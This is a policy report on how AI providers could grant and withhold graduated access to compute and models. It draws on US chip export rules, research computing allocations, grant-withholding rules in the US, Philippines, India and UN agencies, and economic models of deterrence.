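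### The AI Diffusion Rule

The guidelines were part of a much larger set of controls, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Under the rule, companies in the United States and 18 allied places, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could get advanced chips with few restrictions. BIS kept its strict controls on Macau and on countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Buyers everywhere else faced several limits.

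BIS expressed the limits in total processing performance, or TPP, a measure of a chip's computing speed:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

*M* is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles *M* because each step contains two operations. *b* is the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it performs about half as many steps, so its TPP is about the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

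Total processing performance (TPP) measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold is based on the number of calculations a customer has run. A TPP limit therefore treats a user who leaves a thousand chips idle the same as one who runs them all year.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed set out the main limits for the middle group of countries, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converted the national quotas into numbers of chips. Together they describe something close to a ranked series of access levels.

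| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100 chips | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | Notice to BIS |
| National quota | 790 million | 50,000 | A licence, which BIS would normally approve |
| Enlarged national quota | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | An arrangement between the two governments |
| Validated company, in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to just over 5 billion by 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Security standards, reports and audits |

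A company that wanted more than its country's quota allowed could improve its security and apply for validated status. For the country to get the enlarged quota, however, its government had to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

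The limit for validated companies rose every quarter on a fixed timetable, so a company that passed each inspection with no findings got the same increase as one that barely kept its status. As in a staged release, a company that kept its status only had to wait for its limit to rise. BIS could have made the increases depend on the previous half-year's report, which would have completed the graduated-access scheme with few other changes.

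BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, under a new administration, it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, along with the data centre programme. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the older, general list of validated end users remains. Because BIS never enforced the rule, there is no evidence of whether its graded levels of access would have made data centres more secure.

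### Chips for the Gulf

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated with Gulf states one by one. In May 2025 it agreed an AI cooperation framework with the United Arab Emirates. It issued the first licences in October, once the UAE had made plans for reciprocal investment in the United States. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, provided they met security and reporting conditions.

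BIS then gave the UAE much broader access through the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on 10 July. Emirati government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, as can G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Everyone who will own or use the chips must be on the approved list, and the usual bans on military and certain other uses still apply.

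G42 and Core42 have this status only until 6 April 2027. In its explanation of the rule, BIS states that they must apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. It doesn't explain what that would involve. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, found that American export-control experts had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether to take it seriously. G42 might only have to register in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American buyer.

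The security and reporting conditions are meant to prevent misuse. The approved list serves a similar purpose by making it harder for a buyer to pass chips to someone the US government hasn't examined.

An auditor could check whether the UAE had invested what it promised, and an exporting government could hold later shipments until the UAE did so. But this audit would not show whether anyone had diverted chips to a military laboratory. A hold for missed investment could stop shipments to a careful operator, while a careless operator could keep buying because its government had invested as promised.

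The demand that G42 become American is harder to classify. US courts and regulators have more power over a US company, which could make audits and penalties easier to enforce. But G42 could keep a perfect record and still fail to meet the condition. EnterpriseAM lists other plausible motives, including bargaining power over the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge and the administration's interest in taking stakes in important companies. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would undermine G42's offer of data centres outside the reach of US law.

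Under the July rule, BIS considers a commercial company's "compliance capabilities and track record" only when the company wants licence-free access to certain military and industrial goods. BIS lists no criteria for companies that want advanced chips. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. G42 might well get credit for two years of good reports, but the rule doesn't entitle it to any.

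An expiry date can be useful in a graduated scheme because the provider must review the record before access continues. But the review can affect how G42 runs its data centres only if the company knows what BIS will look for in April. At present it can't tell whether to focus on security, investment or finding an American buyer.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. On 15 January 2026 it began to consider some applications case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as an H100 and faster memory.

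To get this treatment, the exporter has to certify nine things, some of which protect the supply of chips to American customers. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay US orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. For each product, the computing power it ships to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers.

The remaining requirements mostly concern who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military use, describe the buyer's physical security, and obtain an account of how the buyer checks its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing time, BIS also wants a list of remote users from China and several other countries. The buyer may not transfer a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

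The rule also requires an independent test of the chips before each shipment. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must examine a sample and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. This catches an exporter who understates the chips' power, but it does not assess the buyer or show what happens after delivery.

None of the nine certifications covers how the buyer used earlier chips. A Chinese company with three years of clean inspections would make the same promises through its supplier as a first-time buyer. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can treat the two differently, and it probably would if it knew of a past violation. But the company can't rely on good conduct to improve its chances.

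The rule includes a small hold on exporters. If BIS disqualifies a testing laboratory, which it can do at any time and for any reason, an exporter using that laboratory loses case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has chosen another qualified one. The exporter knows exactly how to lift the hold, unlike G42 under the Gulf arrangements.

### The draft volume tiers

In March 2026 the press reported on a draft rule that would have sorted chip buyers worldwide by the size of their orders. Orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips would have received a fairly simple review, and larger orders would have faced more conditions. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering whether to require the buyer's country to give security guarantees or invest in American AI.

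The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, one large difference from the draft was that the Diffusion Rule never required anyone to invest in the United States. The department later withdrew the draft.

The draft set a buyer's level by the size of its order, so a company with enough money and a cooperative government could have started at the top. Volume tiers make sense for concentrating inspections on the largest clusters, where a mistake would matter most. To turn them into graduated access, BIS would have had to require a period of good conduct with 1,000 chips before considering an order for 50,000.

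### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released its replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and the new rule took effect three days later. It mainly targets rented compute. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips had been renting time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this practice to data centres in Southeast Asia.

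A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this threshold equals the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold notably low. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed as a small order.

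The threshold applies to the compute these customers receive, not the total size of the data centre. Suppose a data centre in Germany has 20,000 H100 chips and rents 700 of them to a Chinese software company. Those 700 chips come to about 11 million TPP, so the data centre's supplier doesn't need a licence under this rule. If the Chinese company takes another 100 chips, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the data centre needs authorisation. Moving the extra chips to a second site wouldn't remove this requirement if the two sites share work as a single system, because BIS counts them together.

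According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier must be able to provide information about how a data centre it supplies checks its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises suppliers to resolve the problem before shipping.

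This is the closest the current chip rules come to a hold on a user. The data centre owes information, and a cautious supplier will send no more chips until it arrives. But the information is about present customers, and the data centre gets no credit for having answered fully in the past.

An exemption from chip export licensing can also depend on monthly reports. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. They are exempt if the recipient is American or has an American parent, provided they report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. A supplier that stops filing these reports can no longer rely on the exemption.

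For other shipments to those five countries, BIS considers how well the country enforces export controls and how closely it works with American officials. A Malaysian data centre with an excellent record may therefore wait longer for chips because its government enforces controls weakly. A country's record matters when finding missing chips depends on local inspectors. But a company has little influence over that record, so judging the company by it gives the company little reason to behave better.

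BIS will also review licences for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, but it gives no criteria for these reviews. The public can comment on the rule until January, so BIS may still add some. Data centres that already rent out this much compute to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists the missing criteria as an open question, along with what happens to a data centre that applies for a licence but doesn't get one in time.

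The rule goes further than the Diffusion Rule in following chips after delivery. If a data centre starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold two years after buying its chips, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the chips never move. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers of this in writing. The data centre operator is therefore under a lasting condition on equipment it already owns, although BIS can enforce the condition only if it finds out about the change, and then only by imposing penalties or refusing future exports.

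BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its export rules. BIS also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which Congress hasn't passed. A court could decide that BIS may set conditions on selling a chip but not on renting out its computing time, which would leave the supplier's duties in place but weaken the data centre's.

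The November rule kept the UAE's approved list and, for most other shipments to the country, a presumption that BIS will grant a licence. Elsewhere, the repeal of the data centre programme removed the published way for operators to earn easier access through inspections and reports. Private contracts may replace some of that oversight. Katten recommends that data centres ban resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers, suspend them and end their contracts. A data centre with those rights could run its own graduated scheme, if it were willing to sell less to customers who haven't yet built a record.

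### Research computing

Publicly funded computing centres have long rationed time among scientists. ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation, offers four sizes of allocation, called Explore, Discover, Accelerate and Maximize. A larger allocation requires a more detailed proposal and a closer review. Researchers can apply directly for the size their project needs, without first holding a smaller one.

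ACCESS asks for a progress report when a team wants to renew a project. It has also released its smaller allocations in two halves, with a short progress report due before the second. The second half is a tranche, and a missing report acts as a hold on it.

EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, requires a final report once an allocation ends. An overdue report leads to a hold only if the terms of the next call exclude applicants who still owe one. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which has given American researchers access to AI computing since 2024, also awards time project by project. Any scheme like this could easily add a hold, because the same office receives the old report and the new application.

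These reports cover scientific results and the use of the allocated hours, since the centres mainly want to know whether a project deserves more of their scarce computing time. A team that built a dangerous model could still report good results and efficient use of its hours. To screen for misuse, the centres would need to ask who had access to the machines and what the team trained on them.

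## How do funding rules hold back money from recipients with bad records?

Public funders make new payments depend partly on what the recipient did with earlier ones, and several have written this practice into law. Examples include rules in the United States, the Philippines and India, and a common framework for United Nations agencies. ACCESS treats computing time in much the same way, withholding the second half of a research team's allocation if the team owes a progress report. The funding rules differ mainly in how much they leave to an official's judgement. In the Philippines, an unsettled advance automatically blocks the next one, while an American grants officer chooses from a range of conditions.

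### United States: review, conditions and notice

Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets common rules for most US federal grants. Before an agency awards a grant, it must check the applicant's eligibility and financial integrity in government databases. For larger awards, it must also consider information in the government's register of contractors and grant recipients about the applicant's owner, its subsidiaries and any organisation it replaced. A charity that mishandled a grant therefore can't easily escape its record by re-forming under a new name.

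The agency then assesses the applicant's risk. It should look at financial stability, management systems, ability to meet legal requirements, past audit findings, and how the applicant handled earlier awards, including whether it met its reporting duties. The agency must describe its risk criteria when it announces the grant.

Much of the evidence comes from the Single Audit, one yearly audit of all an organisation's federal grants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Audit Requirements* (2026), organisations that spend at least $1 million of federal money in a year must have one. The same rules require the recipient to follow up each finding with a plan to correct it, and the agency to issue a "management decision" on whether the plan is good enough. eCFR's *Criteria for Federal program risk* requires auditors to consider current and prior audit experience when they choose which programmes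 to examine the following year.

A good audit history brings lighter checking. An organisation with two years of punctual audits and no serious findings can qualify as a "low-risk auditee", and its auditor then needs to cover only 20% of its federal spending instead of 40%. This doesn't bring a larger grant, but it is a published reward for a clean record, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers.

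An agency can still make an award to an applicant with a poor record, but attach specific conditions. It can pay by reimbursement, so the recipient spends its own money first and claims it back with receipts. It can withhold permission to start the next phase until it has evidence of acceptable performance on the current one. It can also ask for more detailed financial reports, monitor the project more closely, or require the recipient to get outside help or prior approval for certain decisions.

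Before imposing a condition, the agency must tell the recipient:

- what the condition is
- why the agency is imposing it
- what the recipient has to do to have it removed
- how long the recipient has to do it
- how to ask the agency to reconsider

Once the recipient has put right whatever prompted the condition, the agency must remove it promptly.

If the agency decides that conditions can't solve the problem, it can use the penalties in eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*. It may withhold payments until the recipient takes corrective action, which is a hold in the sense used here. It may also refuse to cover the costs in question, suspend or end the award, deny the project further funding, or begin proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards. These penalties are optional, so two recipients with the same missing report may be treated differently.

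These rules may soon change. The White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed a rewrite on 29 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The rewrite would let agencies suspend any award for up to 90 days if they judged this to be in their own best interest, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* (2026). A recipient suspended on that ground might have nothing to correct. The existing text still applies because Congress has stopped the budget office from finalising the rewrite through 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

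### The Philippines: settling the last advance first

Philippine officials sometimes receive cash advances from the government to pay wages, travel costs or small field office expenses. Section 89 of Presidential Decree 1445, the country's auditing code, forbids giving an official another cash advance until that person has settled or properly accounted for the last one. The Commission on Audit (1997), the national audit office, set out the procedure in Circular 97-002.

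An official gets an advance only for a specific legal purpose. For a field office, the amount can't exceed two months' needs. Once that purpose is served, the official must "liquidate" the advance, which means documenting what was spent and returning the rest. For wages, the deadline is five days after the pay period. For travel, it is 30 days after returning from a domestic trip and 60 days after a foreign one.

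Before an official can receive another advance, the budget department (DBM) requires a certificate from the accountant that the official has liquidated, or accounted for, the previous one. This check doesn't require anyone to judge whether the official is honest or why the papers are late.

Under the circular, the official has complied once the accountant receives the papers, even if the auditor hasn't read them yet. The accountant then has ten days to verify and record the report, and the advance counts as liquidated once that is done. The auditor gets another 30 days to complete the audit. If the auditor rejects a payment, the accountant puts that amount back on the official's account.

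An AI provider could likewise lift a hold when a complete report arrives, audit the report afterwards, and restore the obligation if the report turned out to be false. Slow audits then wouldn't delay honest users, although a dishonest user might get a few weeks of extra access.

If an official does nothing, the auditor sends a demand letter two months after the advance, or three months after it if the official works outside the main station. After another 30 days without a satisfactory answer, the auditor advises the head of the agency to withhold any money due to the official, including salary. The official can also face prosecution, with a fine of up to 1,000 pesos, up to six months in prison, or both.

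The circular treats missing cash much more harshly than late paperwork. If an official can't produce the money during a cash examination, the law treats this as initial evidence of misappropriation and allows no grace period for paying it back.

### India: certificates before the next grant

In India, a body that receives a government grant must submit a utilisation certificate, a formal statement that it used the money for the intended purpose. The Government of India's *General Financial Rules* (2017) make later grants depend on these certificates.

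For a grant that recurs each year, the ministry can release the next year's money only after it gets a provisional certificate for the previous year. It can then release up to 75% of the new grant, so the recipient can get most of the money while the auditors work. It can release the rest only once it has received the final certificate and audited accounts and is satisfied with both. The ministry should also consult internal audit and inspection reports when it approves further grants.

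Similarly, a ministry that pays in instalments within the year can't release the last one until the recipient gives reasonable evidence that it used the earlier ones properly.

A body with a one-off grant may not need another instalment, so the ministry threatens its future funding instead. The certificate is due within twelve months of the end of the financial year and must state whether the recipient met its assigned targets. If it doesn't arrive, the ministry may blacklist the recipient from all future grants and subsidies. The rule doesn't explain how a blacklisted body can get off the list, which makes blacklisting more severe than a hold on payment.

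Before a voluntary organisation receives a grant, members of its executive committee also sign a bond that makes them jointly liable to refund the money, with 10% interest, if the organisation breaks the conditions. This penalty can be far larger than the loss of future support, as with the indemnity in OpenAI's contract.

The Government of India also requires its ministries to avoid giving recipients more cash than they can use. It tells them to check a recipient's bank balance through a central payments portal before each release and to count any unspent money when they approve the next grant. A recipient should preferably hold no more cash than it needs for three months. A ministry doesn't need a utilisation certificate if it is only reimbursing costs that already appear in audited accounts.

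### United Nations agencies: a rating for each partner

The UN's development programme (UNDP), children's fund (UNICEF) and population fund (UNFPA) give cash to governments and charities that carry out projects for them. The United Nations Development Group's *Harmonized Approach to Cash Transfer (HACT) Framework* (2014) describes the procedures the agencies share.

The process starts with an assessment of how well the partner manages money. An outside firm visits the partner, interviews its staff and reviews its documents, normally within four weeks. It then rates the partner as low, medium, significant or high risk. The agencies choose which partners to assess based on how much money they will handle and whether there are warning signs, such as bad audit findings. If a required assessment hasn't happened, the agency uses the latest rating or, if there isn't one, treats the partner as high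 risk.

The agency considers the rating and its past experience with the partner when choosing a form of payment. It can advance cash to the partner, pay the partner's suppliers directly, or reimburse the partner afterwards. An advance normally covers no more than three months' work, with exceptions of up to six months.

At least once a quarter, the partner completes a form reporting its spending and requesting its next payment. A named official must certify that the figures are accurate. The agency can accept, reject or change the amount requested, and it can reject the reported spending. If the partner has cash left over, the two sides can agree to use it in the next quarter, or the partner can refund it.

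Riskier partners also get more checks. In the framework's suggested schedule for a five-year programme, a low-risk partner has one spot check a year, except in the year of its single audit. A moderate-risk partner has up to two spot checks a year and two audits over the five years, while a significant-risk partner has an audit every year. If a check goes badly, the agency may reconsider the partner's risk rating. UNDP tells its staff to use spot checks to find out whether a partner's controls have changed enough to affect that rating.

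This system is the closest of the four to graduated access. Each partner has a risk rating that determines how the agency treats it, and new evidence can raise or lower that rating. But the rating mostly measures financial management, so a new charity with good accountants could be rated low-risk before it had run any UN projects.

The agencies set many of the detailed criteria, so the point at which overdue accounts stop new cash varies by agency. UNICEF lists overdue balances among the signs that a partner is a financial risk. To make holds predictable, an agency would also have to tell partners what date or percentage triggers one.

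### One request for 50,000

Suppose a partner receives 100,000, accounts for 70,000 and asks for another 50,000. What the funder should do depends partly on what happened to the other 30,000, which the partner may still have in the bank or may have spent without keeping receipts. To compare the rules, we can assume each applies to this partner, although the Philippine circular covers only individual officials.

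In the Philippines, the partner gets nothing yet in either case. If the money is in the bank, the partner returns the 30,000 and can then receive a new advance of 50,000 if the budget for its work allows it. If the money is gone, the partner has to find acceptable documents or repay the amount from its own funds.

For India, suppose that the 100,000 was last year's recurring grant and that the partner wants 50,000 for the coming year. If it reports 30,000 unspent, the ministry can count this towards the request and approve a new grant of 20,000:

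50,000 − 30,000 = 20,000

With a provisional certificate, the ministry can release 75% of this, or 15,000. The other 5,000 waits for the final certificate and audited accounts.

Without receipts, the partner can't properly certify the whole grant, and a strict ministry would release nothing. Science departments have more freedom and may release the next grant once certificates show that the recipient has used 75% of the earlier ones. With 70% documented, this partner would still need to document another 5,000.

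A UN agency could also let the partner keep the 30,000 for the next quarter and send only 20,000 more. If the receipts were missing, the agency could reject the request, approve part of it, or pay suppliers directly so that the project continued without the partner handling any cash. If the agency's own rules required a partner to account for 80% of the last advance before getting another, the partner would have to document a further 10,000.

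The US outcome is the hardest to predict. Federal rules limit advances to what the recipient needs immediately, so the agency would expect the partner to use any money in the bank first. If the receipts were missing, the agency could switch to reimbursement, and the partner would have to find 50,000 elsewhere, do the work and then claim the money. The agency could also reject the undocumented 30,000 as a valid cost. If it thought conditions wouldn't help, it could stop payments until the partner fixed its accounts.

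| Rule | The 30,000 is still in the bank | The partner spent the 30,000 without receipts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The partner uses it before drawing more | The official may require reimbursement, refuse the cost or withhold payments |
| Philippines | No new advance until the partner returns it; then up to 50,000 | No new advance until the partner documents or repays it |
| India | 20,000 of new money: 15,000 first and 5,000 after the audit | Nothing under a strict reading; a science department needs proof for 5,000 more |
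| United Nations agencies | 20,000 of new money if both sides agree to carry over the rest | The agency may refuse, reduce the payment or pay suppliers directly |

The example also shows how a hold limits the funder's losses. Let *U* be the money that a recipient has received but has neither accounted for nor returned:

*U* = money received − money accounted for − money returned

Here *U* is 30,000. If the funder paid the full 50,000, *U* would rise to 80,000. If the funder counts the money in the bank towards the request, it limits *U* to 50,000 after the new payment. The Philippine rule brings *U* down to zero before the next advance, so afterwards *U* can't be larger than that advance. An official therefore can't lose or steal more than one advance before the payments stop.

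### What an AI provider could copy

That ceiling is useful only if the advances are small, so the rules limit cash to two or three months' needs. A provider could limit a user's first allocation of compute for the same reason, though the harm from a misused model may not be proportional to the allocation.

The rules also place the burden of proof on the recipient. An Indian ministry can withhold this year's grant without finding out what happened to last year's, because a recipient that doesn't send a certificate doesn't qualify for more money. The standard of proof can rise with the amount of money involved. A signed statement is enough for the first 75% of the new grant, but the rest requires audited accounts. An AI provider might similarly accept a usage report from a customer that wants a few more staff accounts, but require an outside audit from one that wants a more capable model.

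None of the four systems requires a finding of guilt before payments stop. The Philippine official may have been ill, and the Indian charity may be waiting for its accountant. In either case, the funder can withhold the money without accusing anyone of fraud and leave any investigation to people with the time and legal powers to conduct it. Under the American rules, an agency can withhold payments only after a recipient fails to comply, but the failure doesn't have to be deliberate.

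A hold is easier to accept if the recipient knows how to end it. AI providers could use the five-part American notice almost unchanged. When Kestrel Lane, the invented security firm, failed to report a stolen login, the provider could have notified the firm that new accounts and promotions were frozen because an incident report was overdue. The notice would have listed the logs and security changes the provider wanted to see, set a deadline, and named someone who could review the decision.

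Refusing another cash advance doesn't hurt an official who needs no more cash, so the Philippine rules eventually provide for withholding that official's salary. A security firm satisfied with its current level of AI access could likewise ignore a hold on further access, so such a hold needs a time limit. Even if the rules are clear, that doesn't establish how much these threats change people's behavior.

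### The cost of holding money back

Even a strict hold can leave a large backlog. In November 2012, the Philippine Commission on Audit's *Circular No. 2012-004* (2012) demanded the immediate settlement of every cash advance still outstanding from the end of 2011. Those advances were by then at least eleven months old, even though the rule against giving someone a second advance before the first was settled had existed for decades. Officials who leave their jobs add to the problem. *Granting and Liquidation of Cash Advances* (2022), a memo from the University of the Philippines Los Baños, reminded staff that they must still account for the money after they transfer, resign or retire.

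The same memo shows how accounting work piles up at the end of the year. The university issued it after government auditors brought up the requirement that officials settle all cash advances by then. Under Circular 97-002, an official who needs cash in January may get a new advance by submitting a list of expenses against the old one. If the full accounts haven't arrived by 20 January, the accountant has the official's salary withheld. Officials therefore have a reason to send in their papers at about the same time, and the accountants have to check them during their busiest weeks.

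Fixed deadlines also cause trouble when recipients can't meet them. UP Manila's *Guidelines on the Liquidation of CA and Financial Assistance* (2020) made special arrangements for people whose deadlines fell during the Covid quarantine, including some who had taken travel advances in February that were due for settlement in mid-March. A provider that applied holds automatically would need a similar exception for cases such as a hospital that missed a usage report during a cyberattack.

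American universities have had more trouble with repeated questions about individual payments. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, described a grants office that could ask for more information up to three times before rejecting a payment request and making the recipient resubmit it. The office's example of an acceptable explanation covered $2,500 in pay and $500 in benefits. COGR's members also reported getting dozens of "Defend the Spend" emails from the National Institutes of Health, which hadn't issued guidance on how to answer them. Because these demands followed ordinary payment requests, universities with clean audits had to answer them too, and a good record did little to reduce the extra work.

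The UN framework is designed to limit such work. Agencies share the cost of assessing a partner they have in common, and one agency takes the lead so that the partner isn't assessed three times. If more than 90% of an agency's partners are rated significant or high risk, the agency has to re-examine its assessments. A rating that puts nearly every partner in the top risk categories does little to help the agency decide where to send its auditors.

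None of these documents reports how many projects stopped while a recipient looked for receipts. Auditors can find an unsettled advance in the accounts, but the accounts may not show that a clinic opened three months late. India's exception for science departments, which the finance ministry added in July 2017, suggests that officials thought waiting for complete certificates did too much harm to research. Reimbursement can do similar harm that the accounts don't show, because a charity with no savings can't spend 50,000 and wait to get it back. It may have to turn down the grant even if its only fault was poor bookkeeping, while a richer organisation with equally bad records can carry on.

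## Why would the threat of losing access deter misuse?

A charity that loses its next grant over missing receipts, or a security firm that loses its place in Daybreak, is penalized without a court order. Economists have modeled such penalties for decades, mostly to explain crime and pollution. Their models suggest that losing access could deter some misuse that fines can't, but would do very little to stop a user planning one large attack.

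### People who can't pay a fine

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. The authorities can make the offence less attractive by raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 deters as much as a 50% chance of losing 200.

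Police and courts are expensive, so governments are tempted to catch few offenders and punish them severely. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries did so in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. AI providers could do the same, since longer bans with fewer audits would save auditors' wages. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, and providers may hesitate to impose a ban for the same reason. Experienced judges also tend to believe that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence. In Becker's model, this is true of people who enjoy risk. If people who misuse AI enjoy risk, more audits would deter them better than longer bans.

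Becker's examples of punishment include suspending a driving licence and restricting someone's choice of occupation, both of which resemble a demotion. Such punishments matter most when the offender has little money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the remaining $70,000 of liability has no effect on their behaviour. The same applies to an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The indemnity in OpenAI's Daybreak contract has the same weakness, because a small firm can't pay more than it has.

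Shavell considers several remedies, including criminal penalties and safety rules that a firm must meet before it starts. Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. If it can't, an insured firm may take less care than one that stands to lose its own money. A regulator can also require a minimum level of assets, which Shavell (2005) later examined separately, but this requirement shuts out some firms that should be allowed in. An accident at a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of harm but be so unlikely that the expected harm is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily cover the expected harm.

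The threat of losing access to a model can deter a firm that has little money to lose. A company with $30,000 in the bank may earn most of its income using a frontier model, and the provider can cut off access without suing. The threat is limited, though, because the firm can't lose more than the access is worth to it.

Shavell also compares two liability rules, and a provider faces the same choice when deciding what should lead to demotion. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose demotion would cost a firm 100, and better security costs 6 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 5%. If every incident leads to demotion, the security saves the firm an expected 5 a year, so the firm doesn't buy it. If only careless firms face demotion, the security saves the full expected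 loss of 10, which makes it worth buying. The second rule requires the provider to define proper care and check for it, and this is easy for hardware keys but much harder for staff training.

### Harrington's two groups

Many firms obey pollution rules even though inspectors rarely visit and the fines are small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation, which *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) sets out in full and tests. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects firms in the first group and fines them lightly, while it inspects firms in the second group often and fines them heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second, and a firm that passes an inspection in the second group has a chance of moving back.

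In the version Cason and Gangadharan tested, the regulator inspects 20% of the first group in each period and fines violators 50. It inspects half of the second group and fines violators there 300. A violator in the second group therefore expects to pay 150 per period. If complying costs 200, a firm that considers only the current period will violate.

But complying also gives the firm a chance to return to the first group. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the inspection rates in the two groups, *F*₁ and *F*₂ the fines, and *u* the chance that a firm that passes an inspection in the second group moves back. Let *d* be the discount factor, which is the value today of 1 received next period. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives a general condition, which in Harrington's case means that a firm in the second group complies if its cost *c*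 satisfies

c ≤ p₂F₂ + d × p₂ × u × (p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) / (1 − d(1 − p₁))

With *d* at 0.9 and a 90% chance of return, the right-hand side is about 353, so the firm will pay up to 353 to comply even though the expected fine is 150. With a 10% chance of return, the limit falls to about 173, so a firm whose compliance costs 200 will violate. The regulator therefore gets more compliance from the second group when firms have a realistic chance of leaving it.

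Cason and Gangadharan tested this on 114 students, whose earnings depended on their choices. When compliance cost 200, the model predicted that every student in the second group would violate when the chance of return was lower and none would when it was higher. The actual violation rates were 49% and 37%, a difference in the predicted direction but far smaller. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more.

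In the first group, the same students violated between 86% and 89% of the time. The model predicts this too, because firms with moderate costs cheat when inspection is light and comply when it is close. A pollution regulator with a small budget might accept that. An AI provider that copied the arrangement would give its most trusted users the strongest models and the lightest supervision, so violations would be concentrated where they could do the most harm. Inspections need to be at least as frequent at higher access levels as at lower ones.

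Friesen points out that Harrington's two groups don't help a regulator that wants every firm to comply all the time. A firm that always complies has the same costs in both groups, so it has no reason to fear being moved to the second. Graduated access has an advantage over this scheme because a demoted AI user loses a capability that is useful for honest work. Even a user who never intends to break a rule therefore has a reason to protect its access level.

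Even for pollution, the argument is uncertain. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, finds that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs, as would normally be the case for an AI provider. The model in *Regulatory Dealing* also offers a rival explanation for polluters' good behaviour, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere.

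### How large a gain can a demotion deter?

A similar calculation works for access levels. Let *d_v* be the extra value that a user gets in each period from the higher level compared with the lower one, and let *r* be the chance in each period that a demoted user regains the higher level. The user loses *d_v* in the first period of a demotion. With probability 1 − *r* it is still demoted in the next period and faces the same prospect again, discounted by *d*. The total loss *D* is therefore

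D = d_v + d(1 − r)D

which gives

D = d_v / (1 − d(1 − r))

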